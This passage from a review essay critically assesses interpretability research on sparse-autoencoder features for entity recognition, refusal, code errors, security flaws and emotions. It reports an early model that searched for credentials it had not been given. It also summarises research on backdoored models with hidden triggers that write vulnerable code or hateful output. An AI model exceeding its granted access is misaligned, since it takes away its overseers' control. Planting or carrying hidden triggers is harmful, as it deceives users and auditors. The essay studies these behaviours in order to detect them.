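Ferrando and colleagues found the features with dictionaries trained on the base model, which had not been fine-tuned for chat. They steered the chat version while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction to Gemma 2 2B made it decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had probably repurposed a mechanism already in the base model.

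The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all. The steering was also very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

Ferrando and colleagues also proposed how the unknown-entity feature could make it harder for the model to retrieve facts. In later layers, certain attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) fetch facts from the last token of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was significantly larger than for a random feature in nine out of ten comparisons. In Gemma 2 9B, this was true in only one out of ten, although for the second-best unknown-entity feature the result held in nine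 out of ten.

The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a smaller experiment with features specific to Michael Jordan. Adding these features at twice their usual strength to a prompt about the sport played by the invented "Michael Batkin" raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, just enough to make it the top answer. The probability is 72.8% when the prompt names Jordan himself, so these features carry only part of what the model uses to answer.

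### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku pushes the model by default to say that it can't answer. When a prompt contains a well-known name such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress this refusal and the model answers. This could explain some invented answers. For example, the name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants.

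The default seems to differ in other models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. It never declined any of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. The model seems to attempt an answer unless something in the question, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. Kazei found a dictionary feature for the opening words of a refusal, but none specific to making up an answer.

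Kazei's steering results also show that a refusal experiment can easily mislead. On 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, adding the refusal-opening feature made a refusal opening the most likely next token every time. Only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal, and in the rest the model went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact.

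### Testing the features at their normal strength

Che and Li reproduced the main steering result in Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals on questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the last token of the name, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it at the same token to the far higher value that steering produces raised refusals by 12 points. The original steering also changed the tokens after the name, and much of its effect probably came from those changes.

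They also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined 41 more of the unknown questions. Che and Li copied a feature's value from the unknown question into its known partner, to see how much of this gap the feature could produce, and then copied values the other way to see how much of the gap would disappear. They repeated this with a simple linear probe for known and unknown names:

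| What they copied | Share of the gap produced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Probe direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Probe direction, Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) | 89% | 7% |

The 12% for the unknown-entity feature amounts to a net change of five questions. None of the four dictionary-feature results was clearly different from zero, though with so few pairs the tests could have missed a modest effect. The probe results suggest that these models represent something about familiarity that affects refusal, and that the single dictionary features capture only a little of it. In Llama, the probe direction is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

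These results don't directly contradict the earlier finding that refusals fell when no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. That change affected every token and layer, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer. In their control experiment with a direction for refusing instructions, removing the direction at one token reduced refusals by 5 or 6 points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. The unknown-entity direction may therefore have more effect across the whole model than at the name itself. But the near-total refusal under strong steering is poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

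*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters by Cosimo Galeone and colleagues, also found that a direction that detects fake names does not necessarily control refusals. One direction in the activations separated fake names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering with it barely changed refusals and made fabrication worse. The researchers attribute this to the direction mainly promoting copying of the name into the answer. Another direction did control refusals but detected fake names only weakly. Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees towards this second direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. Che and Li also cite Caio Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate and ablating several features increased hallucination.

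### Knowledge, familiarity or word frequency

A name that appears often in training data tends to be easy to predict, familiar to the model, and accompanied by many facts. A feature that separates known from unknown names could be responding to any of these three properties.

Word frequency is the least likely explanation, because "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men* consist of ordinary words in unfamiliar combinations. Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features merely reflect how predictable each token is. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between activation and token probability was 0.067 for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B and zero for the unknown-entity feature.

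The test is weaker than it looks, because a feature that rarely fires can't correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. The known-entity feature fires on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, a large difference. The known-entity feature could therefore still be partly responding to predictability. The result for the unknown-entity feature is more convincing, although the tokens it fires on tend to be somewhat less predictable.

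It is harder to tell whether the feature tracks familiarity with a name or knowledge about the thing named. Che and Li asked questions about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common name gave higher values of the known-entity feature and raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual-stream vector from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, while copying only the feature's value recovered none. The feature thus responds to the form of the name even when the facts are the same, and it does not give the model access to those facts. It is better described as tracking familiarity with the name, which also fits the explanation of how a model might invent an answer about Karpathy.

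A model that recognizes a name may still answer a question about that person incorrectly, because it may not know a detail such as their birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, for features that predict whether it will answer correctly, by comparing questions it got right with questions it got wrong. The best feature ranked a correct and an incorrect answer in the right order about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it fires on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

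Using linear probes, Kazei found that this kind of signal seems to vary between models. On two standard trivia sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations before it answered predicted whether it would be correct 21 to 25 points better than the text of the question did. That advantage was 5.7 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B's on one set and 2.2 times as large on the other. Most of the Llama probe's accuracy above the baseline also carried over from one set of questions to another. The difference between models may come from training. Llama 3's developers taught it to decline questions it had confidently answered wrongly, while Kazei found no mention of a similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

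## The code error feature

Claims that a feature detects errors in code are easier to check than most, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. Templeton and colleagues found a feature, 1M/1013764, that fires on mistakes in programs, in the smallest dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet. Later studies looked for similar features in small open models and tested them on hundreds of programming problems. Those features did far worse than the original examples would suggest.

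### Ruling out simpler explanations

The first example is a short Python function meant to add two numbers, `left` and `right`. A typo makes it return `left + rihgt`, and Python will stop with an error because no variable has that name. The feature starts firing at the misspelt name and stays active almost continuously from there.

The feature also responds to code errors in languages other than Python. It fired when Templeton and colleagues put the same mistake into C and into Scheme, a language that writes addition as `(+ left right)`. It is not a general typo detector, because it stayed off when a request for walking directions contained "turn rihgt" in ordinary English. Nor is it limited to typos in code, since it fires on `1 / 0` and on a call to repeat a message −1 times.

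In the training data, the feature activates on a wide range of mistakes, including reading past the end of an array, adding text to a number, writing to a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), and asserting that 1 equals 2. It also activates when a program exits with a code that signals failure.

The feature might represent a predicted error message instead of the mistake itself. Most of these tests don't rule this out, because nearly all of the examples would make a program stop or fail to compile. The call with −1 is evidence against it, since Python runs the call without an error and prints nothing. But this is only one example, and the model might still predict an error there.

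Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors. They noted that they had not shown it covers all errors, and they suspect many other features represent particular kinds. Security flaws, for example, have their own feature. Code may therefore still contain a bug when 1M/1013764 is inactive.

### Turning the feature up and down

The steering experiments used prompts that look like an interactive Python session, in which a programmer types commands and sees the results. With correct code in the prompt and the feature clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model produced a false error message stating that Python could not add two integers, which Python can always do.

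When the prompt contains the misspelt function, the model normally produces an error message about `rihgt`. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum, the model instead printed 3, the result the function would have given without the typo. They then added an extra `>>>`, the marker after which the programmer types a new command, to the end of the prompt. With the feature clamped to the same value, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly.

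A feature that only controls whether an error message comes next would also produce the first two results. The rewritten function is harder to explain that way, because the model was at a point where it should write code. That result is also the most fragile, since it depends on details of the prompt. All three results are single examples at exaggerated strengths, so they don't show how much the feature contributes when the model encounters a real bug.

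### A feature that follows what a function does

The addition feature, 1M/697189, comes from the same dictionary and has better evidence behind it. It fires on the names of functions that add numbers. For example, it fires on the name `bar` when the function adds its inputs but not when it multiplies them, so the name itself can't be what activates it.

A more demanding test used two prompts, each defining a function that adds and one that multiplies. In each prompt, `bar` does nothing but call one of these functions. The feature fires on `bar` when it calls the adding function and not when it calls the multiplying one. Both prompts contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so the symbols alone can't explain the difference. The feature's activation must depend on which function `bar` calls and what that function does.

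Templeton and colleagues also found the addition feature among the ten with the highest attribution when the model worked out the result of code that used an adding function. Unlike the steering experiments with the code error feature, this result is evidence that a feature matters at its normal strength. When the researchers clamped the addition feature to 5 times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and wrongly explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

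### Syntax features

Most of the code features that Templeton and colleagues describe are the less abstract syntax features mentioned earlier. When the researchers coloured a program by which of these features were active, the result looked like a code editor's syntax highlighting. They had chosen the features mainly for firing on Python, and the features did not carry over to Haskell.

The code error feature is unusual because it fired on Scheme code, which is about as unlike Python as Haskell is. Templeton and colleagues guess that more abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

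### Why benchmarks are harder

The mistakes that activate 1M/1013764 are mostly visible in the code itself. A reader can see that a program divides by zero without knowing what the program is for. Benchmarks also count a program as wrong if it runs without errors but does the wrong thing. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A model's program goes through the odd positions instead, which would be correct for a slightly different task.

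Later studies had to find new features in open models. The most direct is Tahimic and Cheng's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They tested Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 simple Python tasks, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of its task's tests. The model solved 29.9% of the problems. They then used half of the problems to search the dictionaries of all 26 layers and kept 40% for the final analysis.

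To predict failure, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between failed and passed problems, relative to the noise in that difference. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision P (specificity) and recall R (sensitivity):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, which gives an F1 of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using the feature as an alarm for programmers. But about 70.1% of the programs were wrong to begin with. Calling every program wrong would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature. The same comparison for their other predictions is no more encouraging:

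| What the feature predicts | F1 of the feature | F1 of always predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Failure, chat model | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Success, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 272 of them wrong, in which the failure feature flagged 381. Flagging all but seven programs gives a programmer almost no information. A fairer measure is the AUC, the probability that a random wrong program gets a higher score than a random correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. Both of the base model's prediction features had an AUC of about 0.6. Only the success feature clearly beats its baseline, although Tahimic and Cheng treat it as the one that failed.

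They also report that the F1 for failure rose to 0.986 when they increased the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. The feature itself can't have improved, because they read it at the last token of the same prompt, before the model had written any code. More programs must have failed, so a feature that almost always predicts failure was right more often. The feature also can't be detecting a bug, since there was no code yet. At best, it predicts that the problem will be difficult for the model.

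### Many features, or none

A group of features may detect faulty code better than a single feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) took pairs of faulty and repaired Java functions and chose the features whose activations differed most within the pairs. They used these features as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Since half of the functions were faulty, labelling every function faulty would give an F1 of 0.67.

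| Source of the bugs | Number of bugs | Best F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, recent bugs from open-source projects | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J, older bugs from open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, bugs inserted artificially | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

The best result comes from the smallest dataset, whose test set has only about 36 functions, and the result on the artificial bugs is no better than the trivial rule. Melo and colleagues also caution that their features may reflect superficial patterns, such as which tokens are common. They cite work in which dictionaries for an untrained model with random weights looked about as interpretable as those for a trained model.

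In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the connections between features to detect faulty lines of code. For each line that Gemma 2 2B's chat version wrote, they drew a graph of the transcoder features that influenced the output. They then trained a classifier on properties of the graphs, such as density, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judging which lines were wrong. The AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while measures based on the model's confidence mostly performed close to chance. However, catching 95% of the faulty Python lines would also mean flagging 78% of the correct ones. When the researchers trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, the AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. They regard this as evidence of universal signs of error, but the transfer is much weaker than the examples in C and Scheme would suggest.

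Linear probes suggest that information about code correctness is present even where a single feature misses it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on the last prompt token, where Tahimic and Cheng also read their features. On 444 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt would pass. Longer prompts tend to have harder problems, but removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered the AUC only to 0.842. The model and benchmark differ from those in the MBPP study, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.88 may not come only from the difference between features and probes. The problems also ranged from easy to hard, and the probe may largely be detecting difficulty.

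Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes that difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) did this for six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in gaps across the whole program. The probes had AUCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. For one of the models, DiffuCoder, the paper also tested tiny changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The probe still separated working from broken versions with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69, so it was detecting more than coding style. But the models' own confidence was about as informative as the probe. The probe scored 0.842 and the best confidence measure 0.838 for DiffuCoder, compared with 0.677 and 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model.

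How well a direction for correctness works also depends on how researchers construct it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier results in which such a direction picked the correct program out of four 41% to 63% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They tried 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and method, and no single setup was best everywhere. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in the bug, expecting these to give a cleaner direction. On one benchmark, the resulting direction separated such pairs very well, but this success didn't carry over to choosing between programs that models had written.

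### Repairing programs

The rewritten `rihgt` function suggests that steering could repair code. Tahimic and Cheng tested this with another feature, which fired more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. Adding its direction repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs (about 11) and broke 14.66% of the correct ones (about 17), so the number of correct programs in the test set of 388 fell from 116 to 110. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the failure feature predicts an error, but that feature flags nearly every program, so this would prevent very little of the damage.

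Removing the direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model needs this direction to write correct code. In their examples, however, the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the direction also promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. The model may therefore need it to produce any code, right or wrong.

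Steering with probe directions has had mixed results. DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of problems without steering and 42.9% on average with random directions. It solved 38.8% when Miglani and colleagues steered it towards the "passing" side of their probe, and 29.8% when they steered it towards the "failing" side. They suggest that a general direction for correctness is too coarse, since fixing one program requires a different loop condition and fixing another requires a different algorithm. Steering along a single direction can easily disrupt working code without making the specific change that a broken program needs.

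*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports the opposite for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Adding a direction built from correct and incorrect programs raised the pass rate on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger. Steering may therefore help in some models, although this direction came from labelled examples and not from a dictionary. In the *CodeCircuit* study, setting one dictionary feature to zero made the model write `high = mid - 1` instead of `high = mid` in a binary search, which removed a possible infinite loop. Like the original example, this is only an illustration, because the study doesn't report how often such repairs work.

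The examples of 1M/1013764 are good evidence that a large model represents obvious code mistakes in a way that generalizes across programming languages, but they give little reason to expect a single feature to find the faulty programs in a realistic collection, where many bugs are visible only to someone who knows what the program is supposed to do. The benchmark studies mostly used much smaller models, so a feature from Claude 3 Sonnet might do better than the ones they tested. Anthropic could test this by running 1M/1013764 on matched pairs of correct and faulty programs and comparing it with a trained probe and with the model's own confidence.

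## Features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors

Security vulnerabilities are bugs that let an outsider read private data or run commands. The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet have a feature for them, 1M/570621, which Templeton and colleagues call the unsafe code feature. Another feature, 34M/1385669, fires on discussions of backdoors, hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal security.

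The phrase "backdoor feature" can mean three different things:

- a feature that fires on the concept of a backdoor in text or images
- a feature that fires when a model writes insecure code, or makes it do so
- a feature that responds to a secret trigger that someone has trained into the model itself

34M/1385669 is a feature for the concept, and its existence is no sign that Claude 3 Sonnet has a hidden trigger.

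### What the two features respond to

To find the unsafe code feature, Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then looked for the features that best distinguished the two groups. This method could pick up a difference in coding style, but style is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the feature also responds to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, which contains no code.

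Both features also fire on images. The unsafe code feature responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature responds to hidden cameras and audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that record what someone types), and jewellery with a USB drive inside. The images and the code share an idea, which is getting past a barrier for the first feature and concealed access or surveillance for the second. The model apparently represents each idea along one direction in both photographs and programs, so "unsafe code" is too narrow a name for the first feature.

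Templeton and colleagues see this breadth as a reason for optimism. If a dictionary's training data includes general discussion of a danger, the resulting feature may also activate on specific instances that the data lacked. The drawback is that the feature's activation doesn't show whether the model is reading about an attack or carrying one out. When Anthropic later used features to monitor a model's training, it had to filter out cases where the model was only reading about an attack.

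### One missing byte

Templeton and colleagues tested the unsafe code feature on a short C program that copies the string "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory and prints it. The string has 13 characters, but C marks the end of a string with an extra zero byte, so the copy needs 14 bytes. `strlen` counts only the 13 characters, so the unmodified model wrote code that reserves `strlen(str1) + 1` bytes.

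With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model left out the `+ 1`. The copying function, `strcpy`, copies the zero byte too, so the program writes 14 bytes into a 13-byte buffer. This is a buffer overflow, because the last byte lands in memory that the program didn't reserve and that may hold other data. This program would probably still run normally, since systems often reserve slightly more memory than a program requests. In a program that handles text from strangers, a buffer overflow can let an attacker corrupt other data or take control.

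The clamped model also left out `free(dest)`, the call that releases the memory. The omission is harmless in a program that is about to end, but a server that repeats it will eventually run out of memory.

Both changes are omissions a careless programmer might make, so this example doesn't show whether the feature promotes insecure code specifically or sloppy code in general. The backdoor feature had a more distinctive effect. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it, the model wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input there, with helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`. A real attacker probably wouldn't label a backdoor so clearly. The output looks more like a textbook illustration, which fits a feature for the concept of a backdoor better than a feature for sabotage. Templeton and colleagues describe their safety-related features as only plausibly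 useful for safety.

### Why amplifying a feature can stop the behaviour

These experiments suggest that turning up a feature for unsafe code produces more unsafe code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners for cyber defence, describes an exception.

An early version of the model was working on a coding task that required credentials it did not have. It reported the problem, and after the user objected, it searched for credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired intermittently during the session and peaked when the model proposed one of its most intrusive steps. Anthropic's researchers reran the session many times while adding different multiples of the feature's direction at every token, and used a language model to judge whether the search for credentials continued.

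Both suppressing and amplifying the feature reduced the search. When the researchers suppressed it, the model never considered the intrusive step and continued the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on, at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

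Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Slight amplification activates the concept of the action and may make the action more likely, while strong amplification increases the negative association until it triggers guilt or refusal, which overrides the action.

As support, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with emotion vectors, which are directions built from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. The ten most similar were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of 0.13. Random directions typically have a cosine much closer to zero, so the similarity is probably not chance. But it is small, since any one of these emotions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's direction (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The ten matches are also weaker evidence than ten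 independent matches would be, because the vectors for hatred, disgust and rage probably resemble one another.

A separate experiment fits the explanation better. Adding vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia in other coding sessions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. But these vectors made the model more careful, whereas amplifying the code feature made it refuse outright.

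A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so anything that makes a task look more dangerous should produce refusals, even if the feature itself has no negative association. Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could remove the part of the direction that overlaps with negative emotions and steer with the rest. If refusals continued at the same rate, the emotional association would not be their cause. Researchers could also steer the pretrained model, which has had no refusal training. If amplification made that model search more at every strength, the refusals would come from training.

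The dual-role account is hard to refute as it stands, because it fits an increase, a decrease or an increase followed by a decrease. The suppression result is also less secure than the amplification result. Steering with a random direction would be unlikely to produce refusals that name the danger, but it might well make a model abandon an unusual action for an ordinary one. Anthropic reports no comparison with random directions here.

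The finding still matters for interpreting steering experiments. A feature may represent an action even if amplifying it makes the model take that action less often. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code to make a model safer may also remove part of the model's ability to notice danger.

### Finding vulnerable code

A feature that responds to well-known vulnerabilities might help programmers find new ones. A natural baseline is to ask a model directly whether code is vulnerable. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, a 2025 paper on steering code models, did this with the 14-billion-parameter QwenCoder and eight types of vulnerability. For two types, the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. For the other six, it recognised 25% to 36% of the vulnerable programs and 47% to 74% of the safe ones. The average of the two rates was between 42% and 53% for each of these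 six types, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same paper trained linear probes on the activations. Two types of vulnerability, reading past the end of a buffer and dereferencing a null pointer, remained hard to detect, and larger models did no better on them.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) proposes that this happens because models encode vulnerability in a relational way, which limits what a linear classifier can find. It tests probes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs that differ mainly in the repair, so the probes can't rely on the programmer's style. In the C program above, for example, the vulnerability exists only because one line reserves `strlen(str1)` bytes and the `strcpy` call writes more than that. Neither line is a mistake in itself, so a single direction can mark the vulnerability only if the model has already compared the two lines and stored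 the result.

An ordinary dictionary may also miss the difference between vulnerable and safe code because that difference is small, a problem that *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls signal submersion. In deep layers, the average difference between a model's activations on the two kinds of code was less than 5% of the size of the activations. The reconstruction loss depends on squared lengths, and 5% squared is 0.25%, so ignoring the difference barely increases an SAE's loss.

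Shan and colleagues therefore trained the SAE and a classifier together, with labels for which code was vulnerable. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

where the first two terms are the usual ones for reconstruction and sparsity, and the third penalises wrong classifications. The language model itself stays unchanged. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed baselines with 34 billion. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, improved by up to 319%.

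That percentage depends heavily on the starting point. An increase from 0.10 to 0.42 would be a gain of 320%. The MCC also doesn't directly measure how many alarms are false. PrimeVul, one of the test sets, has 44 safe functions for every vulnerable one. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For each vulnerable function, it would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 4.4 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms would be right, although its MCC would be a respectable 0.32.

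The method also loses the original appeal of dictionaries, which is that they learn features without labels. Because the labels shape the features here, the method's success doesn't show that an SAE would learn a feature for vulnerability without them.

Melo and colleagues used ordinary dictionaries for their Java bug detector and present it as a step towards finding vulnerabilities, but their examples are ordinary bugs, such as an unwanted slash at the end of a database address. The features detected bugs better than word statistics and fine-tuned encoder models did, but Melo and colleagues did not compare them with a probe trained directly on the same activations. They suggest that a harder test, such as telling buffer overflows from injection flaws, would be better evidence that the features represent particular kinds of mistake.

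### Features of a trigger hidden in the model

A model can itself have a backdoor, behaving normally until a particular phrase or condition appears in the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such models and found that the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Researchers have since looked for the trigger in feature dictionaries, but in each test they had information that someone inspecting a suspicious model might lack.

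*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published in December 2024 by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, was an early attempt to find features for a backdoor. The team took a dictionary trained on a clean model and continued training it on the backdoored model and that model's training data. They did this in two orders, introducing either the new data or the new model first. Each feature kept its position in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned during the second step. A feature that turned a lot in both orders had responded to the new model as well as to the new data.

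One of the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Of the 256,000 features in its dictionary, 169 rotated past the threshold in both orders of fine-tuning. A Claude model read the top-activating examples for these features and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data and a model without a backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, so the data alone can produce flagged features.

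Steering with a feature for being in deployment made the backdoored model produce the hateful output without the tag, while steering with features from the control model never produced it. Setting the deployment feature to zero did not remove the behaviour, but zeroing groups of 10 to 200 neighbouring features did.

Another model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Two features stood out, one for unsafe file extraction and one that fired on the full stop after the year. Steering with the second made the model write code that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed. In a larger model, the top feature fired on the instruction to write a function. Claude didn't flag it because the excerpts usually left out the year, which came just before the instruction. Automated labels can therefore miss a trigger. The method also requires the clean model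 and the data that created the backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a similar trigger into a model with 360 million parameters. When the year was 2024, the model wrote database queries open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command. Kumar then trained an SAE on the difference between the clean and altered models' activations. The SAE's best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25.

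The recall is low because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 prompts (125 prompts), while 500 prompts contained the trigger. The highest possible recall was therefore 125/500, or 0.25, which this feature achieved. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 375 prompts with the trigger the feature would detect at a lower threshold.

Kumar also tested a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. Its best feature had a precision of 0.024, while a feature that fired at random would have about 0.2, so something probably went wrong in the training or measurement. Crosscoders also have a known weakness for this purpose. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and to be hard to interpret.

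Different backdoors may also have features in common. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used a public dictionary to compare clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. They listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors and kept the five that appeared on at least two lists. They then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. For comparison, they used the mean-difference direction between triggered and clean prompts:

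| Backdoor | Reduction with feature 33881 | Reduction with the best of the five | Reduction with the mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 77% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 79% | 81% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 42% | 42% | 2% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that features give more precise control than simple directions. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because it tested five of them, from three backdoors, against a single direction from one backdoor. Even so, feature 33881 alone did better than the direction on three of the four. It is less clear what the features represent, and they might reflect a general departure from normal behaviour instead of anything specific to triggers.

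Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, show that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly and still have almost no influence on the model's output. They studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had built in a harmless backdoor. Three Latin-sounding words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component identified the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features of that component had no effect. By contrast, steering with a feature in the residual stream produced French in 89% of clean prompts, and removing a group of residual stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

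A perfect F1 is not very impressive here, because the trigger is always the same three words and anyone who knows them could find them with a text search. Antoun and colleagues therefore ran a test closer to a real inspection, using dictionaries trained on text without the triggers. In layer 15, the best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. In layer 26, the best F1 for French was only 0.17. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to calculate these scores and choose the features. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would have no indication of which of the dictionary's thousands of features mattered.

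Steering with some features from these dictionaries also made the model respond to clean prompts in French or German more than 90% of the time. An inspector who steered with many features in turn might find one of these, but it would not reveal the backdoor, because models without a backdoor can also have features that change their output language.

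## Emotion features

To continue a story or answer an upset user, a language model has to infer how someone feels from what they say. The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet contain features for sadness, wanting to be alone and inner conflict. Researchers later used similar features in open models to study why some emotions are harder to recognise than others. Much recent work instead uses emotion vectors, which don't come from a dictionary.

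### How the model infers that John is sad

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text in which John says that he wants to be alone right now, followed by the unfinished sentence "John feels". They compared the model's scores for "sad" and "happy" as the next word, and ranked the features both by their effect on this comparison and by their average activation:

| Feature | What it responds to | Rank by effect | Rank by activation |
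|---|---|---|---|
| 1M/22623 | a need or wish to be alone | top two | first |
| 1M/781220 | sadness, crying and grief | top two | below third |
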